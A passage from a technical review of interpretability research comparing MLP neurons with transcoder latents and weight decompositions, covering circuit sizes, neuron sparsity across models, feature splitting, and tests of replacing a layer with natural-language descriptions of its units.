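With integrated gradients, neurons still gave somewhat larger circuits than SAE latents. With RelP, the difference in size disappeared, and about 200 of Llama 3.1 8B's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores in both directions. The same general pattern held in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and quadrupling the number of SAE latents in the 2-billion-parameter model made little difference.

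But 200 is not the number of neurons the model uses to write the verb. The circuit only had to supply what distinguishes a singular subject from a plural one, because the other neurons kept their average activations, which preserve whatever the test sentences have in common, and the attention layers ran as usual. The same neuron also counts separately at each token position.

The connections between neurons are less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 0.8. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

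### From Dallas to Austin

Anthropic's researchers used a CLT to study how a model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found latents for the intermediate step, Texas, and for the answer. Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps among the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

On the Dallas question, they kept every neuron whose estimated contribution was at least 0.5 percent of the combined score of the five likeliest next tokens, then excluded 12 by hand. From the remaining 257, they selected 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups: capitals, states, Dallas, Texas, saying a capital, and saying Austin. The groups match those from the CLT study, although the model and units were different.

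They then multiplied the activations of each group by a factor between −4 and 4. Every group except the one for states could change the model's top answer, usually in a way that made sense. For example, the model named the capitals of other states when they suppressed the Texas neurons. They also scaled the activation of one neuron from layer 23 on all 50 questions in their dataset. Its description mentions the word "is" in statements about state capitals, and scaling it could switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the questions.

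The interventions are good evidence that these neurons matter. The match with the CLT's groups is weaker evidence, because the researchers already knew which steps to look for and chose 23 of 257 neurons by their descriptions. Some descriptions fit loosely. One neuron in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the Austin group to words ending in "un". Researchers make similar choices when they merge and select latents by hand for CLT graphs.

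Gated neurons also make tracing harder. Two plain ReLU neurons, like two transcoder latents, are connected by a single fixed weight. A gated neuron has two fixed weights from each earlier neuron, one into its gate and one into its up value, and the effect through each depends on the value of the other. The same connection can therefore be strong in one sentence and nearly irrelevant in another. For example, if an earlier neuron adds 1 to the up value, the later neuron's activation rises by about 2.9 when the gate value is 3, but falls by about 0.14 when the gate value is −3.

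### The missing comparison

The agreement benchmark compares neurons with SAEs but not with transcoders. The appendices add the Gemma 2 models, further tests of RelP and several case studies, but no transcoders. Arora and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new kind of dictionary compare it with neurons, so they would presumably welcome a comparison with transcoders.

Earlier comparisons of neurons and transcoders in the same model gave mixed results. Transcoder latents did better in the study of years in GPT-2 small, while neurons matched the Jacobian better in late layers of Gemma 3. The first result covers only one behaviour in one layer of an old model, and the second is not about descriptions or circuits. Nobody seems to have traced the same behaviours in the same model with both kinds of unit, choosing units of both kinds by their estimated effect.

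### Goodfire's study of a larger model

The most extensive case for neurons comes from Goodfire. In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The experts chosen for a token have 4,096 neurons per layer, and a shared expert also processes every token.

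Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 activations and set the other 92.2 percent to zero. The loss rose by 2.9 percent, which would be about 0.06 nats for a model with a loss of 2. The weak activations therefore contribute little to the model's predictions.

Next, for each text that strongly activated a neuron, the researchers traced which earlier units drove the neuron and which later units used its output. They grouped the texts by these connections rather than by whether they looked related. Two texts on different subjects can end up in the same group if the neuron does the same job in both. Most neurons had either one group or one that mattered far more than the others. Exceptions included a Colorado neuron with a rare second role involving tornadoes, and the researchers accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

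They had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions, which they tested in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to tell text that activates the neuron from random text, and was right 95 percent of the time.
- A model used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token. Putting these predictions in place of the real activations recovered 73 percent of the damage that could be restored after switching the neuron off.
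- A model wrote new text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy, for the same reasons as detection tests on latents. The second is more demanding because the description has to be good enough to partly replace the neuron. But the 73 percent is a share of the loss increase that could be reversed, which may be less than the full increase. If switching off a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that could be reversed, recovering 73 percent would lower the loss by about 0.006. The test also covers only strong activations.

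These are impressive results for units that many researchers had given up on, but they can't be compared with the fuzzing and detection scores of transcoders. The studies used different models, judges and example texts. Goodfire's agents could also run experiments on a neuron, while the explainer in the January 2025 transcoder comparison saw only 40 examples. Such agents might write better descriptions of transcoder latents too.

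### What counts as one job

A month before the Goodfire study, Cammarata, one of its co-authors, reported preliminary audits of a different model, Qwen3-32B. About 90 percent of "neuron poles" had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that is positive on one kind of text and negative on another counts as two poles. A neuron with two unrelated jobs can therefore be counted as two poles with one job each, if the jobs have opposite signs.

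The figure also depends on how many weak activations one includes and what one considers a single thing, as Cammarata acknowledges. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Another began training as a detector for the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This history explains the mixture, but someone predicting when the neuron is active still needs to know everything it responds to.

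Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, interpreted neurons by the concepts their output vectors contribute. They tested these interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct shows why a neuron's output can be easier to interpret than its input. It is active on a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The prompts have little in common except their answer, "John", which the neuron promotes in both cases. An automated description of the texts that activate the neuron doesn't include the name.

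The 1 percent figure is compatible with older findings that neurons respond to unrelated texts, because it measures only whether a neuron's contribution is mixed in a given case. A neuron whose contribution isn't mixed can still be hard to predict from its input. A description that covers both input and output still has to specify when the neuron will add "John".

Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, so making the model get one wrong required changing many of them, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. Shone and Dunlap (2026) then tested neurons on practical tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled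 examples. Neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour.

Theory also gives a reason to think neurons might be cleaner than the superposition hypothesis suggests. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models compress features in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons, because the residual stream needs compression much more. In GPT-2 small, for example, 36,864 neurons share a stream of 768 dimensions. Linsefors also argues that superposition in both places would produce too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably use more resources than the superposition saved.

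As evidence, Linsefors notes that VPD, which splits a model's weights into simple pieces, found fewer active pieces than neurons in the MLP layers. If the layers computed many more features than they have neurons, one might expect more pieces. But this result comes from a four-layer model, and VPD could have missed rare pieces or merged several into one.

### More neurons in larger models

Goodfire's sparsity figure came from one model. In late November 2026, inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, 17 of them dense (without separate experts). The study fixed the rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9 percent and counted how many of the most active neurons each model had to keep.

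In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed on each token still rose:

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token, whole model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
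| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Part of the increase comes from depth. The smallest Gemma 3 model has 18 layers and the largest has 62, so the number per layer rose about sixfold, from roughly 780 to 4,600. The test is also slightly stricter for larger models, because they start with a lower loss and 2.9 percent of it is a smaller amount. Neither effect seems large enough to reverse the trend in Gemma 3.

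The study also found that Goodfire's count leaves out the shared expert, which stayed fully active. Including it raises the share of active neurons the model keeps from 7.8 percent to about 18 percent, or from roughly 320 to 830 neurons per layer. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, 12 percent were enough, or about 550 per layer on average.

Expert neurons look selective because their strongest activations fall on only a few different tokens, but this is partly because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method grouped the tokens instead. The study had not yet repeated this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

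This is consistent with the finding that most neurons have one main role, because the study measured how many neurons are needed, not how well anyone can describe them. But the result means that even with perfect descriptions, an account of everything a large model does on one token would involve hundreds of thousands of neurons.

### Active neurons and active latents

Transcoders have far fewer active units:

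| Model | Unit | Active per token and layer | What the count omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 18-layer model | CLT latent | about 5 | reconstruction error; earlier latents that write to the layer |
| Qwen3-8B | CLT latent | 10 | reconstruction error; earlier latents that write to the layer |
| Pythia 160M | skip transcoder latent | 32 | reconstruction error; the skip path |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | expert neuron | 320 | weaker activations; the shared expert |
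| Gemma 3 270M | neuron | about 780 | weaker activations |
| Gemma 3 27B | neuron | about 4,600 | weaker activations |

The gap is too large to be explained by the choice of models, but the neuron and latent counts come with very different amounts of error. The neuron counts come from sparsifying every MLP layer while keeping the rise in loss to 2.9 percent. The ordinary per-layer transcoders that Bushnaq and colleagues trained raised their small model's loss by 21 to 37 percent, and the best ones trained on final predictions raised it by about 7 percent. To stay within 2.9 percent, a transcoder would need more active latents or a larger dictionary. If the loss could instead rise by 20 percent, researchers could drop many more neurons. A fair comparison would use the same model and hold the loss equal.

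The neuron counts are probably also higher than necessary, because both sparsity studies kept the neurons with the strongest activations, not those with the largest effect on the prediction. Far fewer neurons can be enough when researchers choose them by effect and ask about a single contrast, as in the agreement circuit. For that kind of question, 200 neurons may be as readable as a transcoder graph. A full account of what happens on a token is clearly shorter with transcoders but clearly more accurate with neurons.

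Transcoders have many more units in total than the model has neurons. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, while its CLT has about 390,000 latents and its per-layer transcoders have 1.6 million. Although a reader has fewer latents than neurons to look up for one prediction, describing all the latents means writing many more descriptions.

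## Can every unit be described well enough to replace the layer?

Most of the evidence so far comes from samples, such as a few hundred latents or a single prompt. Describing a whole layer is a much larger job. A direct test of whether someone has done it is to have a reader predict what every unit does on a new text from the descriptions alone, then run the model on those predictions. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tried this on one layer of a small model in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, and the result was barely better than deleting the layer's output.

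### What an exhaustive description needs

A complete description of an MLP layer has four parts:

- a finite list of units that stays much the same when someone repeats the analysis with another random seed or a larger dictionary;
- a description of every unit on the list, including those that almost never fire and those that fire nearly all the time;
- an account of whatever the units leave out, which for a transcoder means its reconstruction error and any skip matrix;
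- enough precision in the descriptions to predict when each unit is active, and how strongly.

All four parts are in doubt with transcoders, whereas only the descriptions are in doubt with neurons, because the model fixes the list of neurons and nothing is left out.

Explaining how the model computes also requires understanding the connections between units. Two layers with 131,072 latents each have about 17 billion weights between them, and *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* argues that interference between units would remain even if the units were perfect. In Paulo and Belrose's test, the reader predicts activations from the text without using the weights, so a layer could pass before anyone understood how its units get their inputs.

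### How long the list is

The largest transcoders in the January 2025 comparison with SAEs had 131,072 latents for one layer. The table shows what that size, and the smaller one for Pythia 160M, would come to if every layer had a transcoder:

| | Pythia 160M | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 16 |
| Neurons per layer | 3,072 | 8,192 |
| Transcoder latents per layer | 32,768 | 131,072 |
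| Neurons in the whole model | 36,864 | 131,072 |
| Latents in the whole model | 393,216 | 2,097,152 |

In Llama, one layer's transcoder has as many latents as the whole model has neurons. A person who spent one minute checking each description, eight hours a day, would need about nine months for the neurons and about 12 years for the transcoder latents across all layers.

Language models can write the descriptions much faster than that. Automated descriptions already exist for all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so describing every unit of a mid-sized model is feasible. Describing them all accurately is harder. For example, the automated description of the neuron that Shone and Dunlap found promoting "John" doesn't mention the name.

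### Why a transcoder's list keeps growing

The number of latents is a choice that researchers make before training, and feature splitting means that a larger dictionary will usually find a use for the extra ones. A small example shows why. Suppose an MLP layer reacts to the word "the" by writing $d+u$ in legal texts and $d-u$ in recipes, where $d$ has length 1 and $u$ is at right angles to it and half as long. A transcoder could handle this in three ways:

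| Latents | Active on each "the" | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| one, which writes $d$ | 1 | 0.25 |
| three, which write $d$, $u$ and $-u$ | 2 | 0 |
| two, which write $d+u$ and $d-u$ | 1 | 0 |

The second row is arguably the best description, since it has one latent for the word and others for the kind of text. But the third row has the same error with fewer active latents, so training pushes the transcoder toward it. Two narrower latents replace the general one for "the". If the layer also treats contracts slightly differently from statutes, a larger dictionary can split the legal latent again.

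The training objective doesn't prevent this. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a transcoder could end up with a separate latent for every training example, memorising the data without finding any general pattern. Quirke and colleagues describe the same limit and conclude that the right width is a compromise between accuracy and latents coarse enough to be interesting, which would mean that no width gives a complete list of latents.

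Bushnaq and colleagues tested how strong the effect is in their four-layer model. They trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders at two sizes, about 4,000 and 32,000 latents, and counted the live latents, those that fire at least once per million tokens. Nearly all were live at both sizes, so the live count grew roughly in proportion to the dictionary size.

That result could also occur without splitting, if the larger dictionaries contain features that the smaller ones lack. To check for splitting, the researchers compared decoder vectors across sizes and counted two latents as a match if their vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5. In the example above, $d$ has a similarity of 0.89 with both $d+u$ and $d-u$, so it would have two matches. In the smaller per-layer transcoders, 57.0 percent of latents had more than one match in the larger ones. Thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7 gave similar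 results.

The check covers only what latents write, so two latents that respond to unrelated texts but promote the same word would also count as a split. Some of the 57 percent may be such cases, though it would be surprising if most were.

### A count that stays flat

By contrast, VPD, which splits a model's own weights into simple pieces, ended with about the same number of live pieces regardless of how many it started with. Bushnaq and colleagues ran it with half, one, two and four times the number of pieces in their main experiment, a range of about 19,000 to 156,000. Every run ended with between 6,500 and 7,000 live pieces and had about the same sparsity and accuracy. Only 2.7 percent of the pieces in the smallest run had more than one match in the largest. The researchers report the same pattern in every other model they have decomposed, including toy models whose true parts they knew.

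VPD discourages splitting one piece into near-copies because it tests unnecessary pieces in many on-off combinations. If three near-copies replaced one piece, each marked as necessary in only one context, switching on the other two in any of those contexts would roughly triple the output. Training searches for combinations that cause this kind of damage. Transcoder training does not test inactive latents by switching them on.

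The four-layer model has 12,288 MLP neurons, so it has little more than half as many live pieces as neurons. For the main run, the paper also gives a total of 9,972 live pieces across all 24 matrices, including those in attention. The two totals use different thresholds and may cover different matrices, but both are below the number of neurons. Linsefors cites this shortfall as evidence against superposition.

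Comparing the list lengths understates the difference, because a neuron has an input vector in one matrix and an output vector in another, while a piece belongs to a single matrix. If each vector counted as a piece, the neurons would come to 24,576 pieces. However, the pieces of the first matrix still connect to those of the second through the original neurons, so describing every piece doesn't yet describe the layer's function.

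### The same number of units, but different ones

A stable list also needs the same units to turn up each time. Bushnaq and colleagues trained each kind of decomposition with five random seeds, found the closest counterpart of every vector in another run, and averaged the cosine similarities:

| Method | Average similarity to the closest counterpart |
|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder, trained to match the layer's output | 0.81 |
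| Cross-layer transcoder, trained to match the layers' outputs | 0.61 |
| VPD, input vectors | 0.52 |
| VPD, output vectors | 0.48 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on final predictions | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on final predictions | 0.35 |
| VPD before training | 0.13 |

Ordinary per-layer transcoders do best here by a wide margin. With a fixed dictionary size, they learn mostly the same latents each time they are trained, while VPD finds about the same number of pieces each time but often different ones.

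This also weakens the geometric check. The average VPD output vector doesn't reach the 0.5 threshold even with its closest counterpart in a run of the same size. Many pieces therefore have no match, let alone two, which probably explains some of the gap between 57.0 and 2.7 percent. The flat count is better evidence because it doesn't depend on matching.

The number of pieces does depend on other settings. VPD penalizes pieces that are necessary too often, and the researchers report that setting this penalty too low tends to give fewer pieces, each with several unrelated meanings, so a low count can be a result of mixed pieces. Even in their finished decompositions, some pieces seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on the sign of the input.

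Bushnaq and colleagues aren't sure how much weight to give to agreement between seeds. They think a network may have many equally good decompositions, in which case no method would converge on a single list. A description of every unit would then be exhaustive only for one training run, a problem that neurons don't have.

### Units that fire too rarely or too often

To describe a latent, an automated pipeline needs texts that activate it. If 32 of 131,072 latents are active on each token, the average latent is active on one token in 4,096, or about 2,400 times in a sample of 10 million tokens. But rates vary widely, and a latent that is active once per million tokens has only about ten examples in that sample. That is far fewer than the 90 used in the January 2025 comparison, 40 to write each description and 50 to test it.

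Bushnaq and colleagues had a language model write labels of about eight words for the 10,000 pieces that fired most often. They left the rest unlabelled because those had too few examples for a reliable label. This matters little if the unlabelled units are few or do almost nothing. But 100,000 latents that each fire once per million tokens would together fire about once every ten tokens, so leaving out all the rare ones could leave gaps in a lot of text. Collecting more text would provide more examples, but each description would take more compute.

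Near-constant units have the opposite problem. They are active on almost every token, so their activating examples are just ordinary text. Two pieces in the four-layer model's attention weights were necessary on 96.7 and 99.8 percent of tokens. The researchers used experiments to work out what they do. Removing the first made the model pay much less attention to the tokens just before the current one, and the weights between the two pieces were strongest at short distances. So a near-constant unit can have a clear function, but a pipeline that uses only activating examples is unlikely to find it.

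The automated labels also missed that two other attention pieces respond to position. Both tend to be active just after the first token of a text, whatever the words are.

### Running a layer from its descriptions

The hope behind the rewriting experiment predates transcoders. Hubinger's 2019 account of "microscope AI" proposed studying a network for what it has learned instead of using it directly. Paulo and Belrose reasoned that if a transcoder's latents are interpretable enough, their descriptions should be able to replace the encoder, and that in the limit one could rewrite every MLP layer this way.

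They trained a skip transcoder with 32,768 latents, 32 of them active at a time, on the sixth layer of Pythia 160M. They used the usual pipeline to write a one-sentence description of each latent. For each test text, they then asked Llama 3 8B to rate from 0 to 9 how strongly the last token matched each latent's description. The prompt included a score for the description's quality and a warning that most tokens would be unrelated to it. The prediction was the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability Llama gave each.

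This average is almost never zero. If Llama is 90 percent sure of 0 and gives the other 10 percent to 5, the prediction is 0.5, although the latent is probably off. Across thousands of latents, the predictions were far too high. Paulo and Belrose corrected them with quantile normalisation, which keeps the order of a latent's predictions but gives them the distribution of its real activations:

$$\hat{z}_i = F_i^{-1}\big(G_i(p_i)\big)$$

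Here $p_i$ is the prediction for latent $i$, $G_i(p_i)$ is the share of that latent's predictions that are no higher than $p_i$, and $F_i^{-1}$ gives the latent's real activation at the same rank. If a latent is active on one token in 1,000, only the top 0.1 percent of its predictions stay above zero. They then kept the 32 largest values, as the transcoder does, and used the decoder vectors to turn them into an output.

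The real activations came from 10 million tokens, since they take almost no time to compute. The predictions covered only one token from each of 10,000 texts, because every latent needs its own question for each token. Even this sample required about 328 million questions for a single layer of a small model.

Paulo and Belrose compared the resulting losses with earlier versions of Pythia, saved partway through its training. The shares are rough, because the loss did not fall steadily from one saved version to the next:

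| What stands in for the layer | Pythia reached a similar loss after |
|---|---|
| the transcoder, with its real activations | 25% of its training data |
| descriptions, with normalisation | 10 to 15% |
| nothing (the output set to zero) | about the same |
| descriptions, without normalisation | almost no training |

Even perfect descriptions could only have brought the model up to the first row, because the transcoder has errors of its own. The actual descriptions recovered almost none of the gap between deletion and the first row. Predicting that every latent was inactive, without using the descriptions at all, would have done nearly as well.

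The researchers also replaced only part of the encoder and kept real activations for the other latents. Replacing the best-described latents first worked better than replacing random ones, which did more harm than zeroing. In a smaller test with 1,000 texts, an SAE on the residual stream gave similar results to the transcoder.

One variant did beat deletion. It took the distribution of real activations from the test texts themselves instead of the 10 million tokens. This gives away part of the answer, since it reveals how often each latent fires on those texts, though not on which ones. Paulo and Belrose expect that predictions for 100,000 texts would make the ordinary method nearly as good, because the fit was clearly worse with 1,000 texts than with 10,000, but they couldn't afford to check. Their guess is reasonable, but even if it is right, the descriptions would be only somewhat better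 than having no layer at all.

The test was also easier than describing the whole transcoder in words, because the descriptions only had to replace the encoder, which determines when latents are active. Each latent's output was still specified by a vector of 768 numbers, and the skip matrix had no description at all.

### Why 99 percent is not enough

Specificity is the share of inactive latents that a reader correctly calls inactive. On any token, 32,736 of the 32,768 latents are inactive, so even a small error rate produces a lot of false activations:

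| Specificity | False activations per token | True activations, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6,547 | 32 |
| 99% | 327 | 32 |
| 99.9% | 33 | 32 |
| 99.99% | 3 | 32 |

Paulo and Belrose measured a specificity of around 80 percent. At that level, about one in 200 of the latents that the reader calls active is actually active. A reader needs a specificity of about 99.9 percent for half of the latents it calls active to be active, even if it misses no active latents.

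Larger dictionaries make the requirement stricter. With 131,072 latents and 32 active, a specificity of about 99.98 percent still produces as many false activations as true ones. Widening a transcoder to reduce its reconstruction error therefore makes it harder to simulate using descriptions of its latents.

A rough calculation shows how false activations can cause more error than setting the output to zero. Suppose that each of the 32 active latents should write a vector of length 1, in unrelated directions, so the correct output has a squared length of about 32. If the reader gets each of these activations wrong by half, the squared error is 32 × 0.25 = 8, or 25 percent of the total. Another 327 false activations of only 0.3 each would add 327 × 0.09, or about 29, bringing the error to around 117 percent, compared with 100 percent for setting the output to zero.

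Normalisation removes most of the false activations, but also some true ones. The average latent in this transcoder fires on about ten of 10,000 texts, so normalisation keeps roughly its ten highest predictions. If the description only places the ten real cases somewhere in the top 100, about one of them survives. Paulo and Belrose explain their result this way, with the reader predicting too many false activations before normalisation and missing too many true ones after it.

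The problem is even worse for rare latents. With predictions for 10,000 texts, the correction can't make distinctions finer than one in 10,000, so it can't be calibrated properly for a latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens.

Feature splitting adds to the problem. If a dictionary has split every broad feature into eight narrow latents, and each description fits all eight, then whenever one is active the reader also reports the other seven. With 32 active latents, that gives 224 false activations, or a specificity of 99.3 percent, even though every description correctly identifies the broad feature. If the reader picked only one of the eight, a wrong pick would do less harm than a random error, because the eight write similar vectors. But if all eight count as active, the output is several times too large.

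Paulo and Belrose suggest showing the explainer pairs of very similar latents, so that it has to describe how the latents differ. Quirke and colleagues similarly propose that the tests use inactive texts that resemble the active ones.

Neurons would fail in a different way, because the reader would need a reasonably accurate value for hundreds of them at once, or thousands in the largest Gemma 3 model. In the count by inneratom-ai, the smallest Gemma 3 model needs about 780 of the 2,048 neurons in each layer. False activations would hardly matter, since a reader with a specificity of 99 percent would add only 13 to those 780. The reader would also have fewer questions to answer per token, 3,072 instead of 32,768 in Pythia 160M.

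### Latents that can only be on or off

Because weak activations are the hardest to describe, Quirke and colleagues tried doing without strengths altogether. Their binary skip transcoder chooses the $k$ latents with the largest values, as TopK does, and then sets each of them to 1:

$$\mathrm{BT}(x) = b + Sx + \sum_{i \in K(x)} d_i$$

where $K(x)$ is the set of chosen latents. A description now only has to say whether the latent is on. The cost is a larger rise in the model's prediction loss, because a latent can no longer write a little of its vector on one token and a lot on another.

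On SmolLM2-135M, a model with 135 million parameters, the on-off latents lost their lead in fuzzing scores when the researchers weighted latents by how often they fire, because a few on-off latents fired very often. In one layer, the most frequent on-off latent fired on more than half of all tokens, with no pattern that the researchers could see, while no ordinary latent fired on more than a tenth. If 99 latents each score 0.9 and fire on one token in 1,000, and one more scores 0.5 and fires on every second token, the plain average is 0.90 but the weighted average is 0.57, because most of the activations come from the low-scoring latent.

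Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information previously carried by weak activations moved into these busy latents. If so, forcing latents to be cleaner only moves what is hard to describe elsewhere. They think some of it may always remain, but say they can't prove this. They don't recommend on-off latents for most purposes.

Their one test on a larger model came out differently. These are the scores for SmolLM2-1.7B, averaged over four layers. They are F1 scores, which combine how many of the judge's positive answers are right with how many of the real positives it finds:

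| | On-off latents | Ordinary latents |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, plain average | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Fuzzing, weighted by frequency | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Detection, plain average | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Detection, weighted by frequency | 0.702 | 0.670 |

Here the gain remains after weighting, clearly on fuzzing and narrowly on detection. But this result comes from a single training run, while the small model's results come from three runs per setting. Ordinary latents also have exactly the same detection score with and without weighting, which is a little odd. The gain may depend on model size, but one run isn't enough to tell.

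On-off latents would make a rewriting test simpler, since the reader would no longer have to guess how strongly each latent fires. They would not solve the problem of specificity, because the reader would still have to pick 32 latents out of tens of thousands. Quirke and colleagues scored descriptions in the usual way and did not use them to run a layer.

### Why one neuron is easier than a layer

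The later simulation by Tigges and colleagues undid 73 percent of the restorable damage from switching off a neuron, which looks much better than Paulo and Belrose's result. Better descriptions may explain part of the difference, but the test was also easier, mainly because it covered only strong activations.

We can apply the invented numbers from the calculation above to a single unit that fires on one token in 1,000 with a strength of 1. If a reader's prediction is off by half whenever the unit fires, the squared error on those tokens is 0.25, compared with 1 for deleting the unit. On those tokens, the description recovers 75 percent of the loss in accuracy. But if the reader also predicts 0.3 on 1 percent of the other tokens, where the unit is silent, these false alarms add about 0.9 to the squared error over 1,000 tokens. The total is then about 1.15, which is worse than deleting the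 unit. A description can therefore do well on strong activations and fail on ordinary text.

Replacing one neuron also leaves all the others exact, so later layers receive nearly normal input. When the whole layer is rewritten, every unit has errors at once, and some of these errors will point in the same direction. For example, a reader that misunderstands a sentence about banks will probably misjudge every unit related to banks. For small errors, the loss rises roughly with the square of the total error. Ten equal errors in unrelated directions therefore raise the loss about ten times as much as one error, while ten in the same direction raise it about a hundred times as much. Testing units one at a time can't detect this effect, however many are tested.
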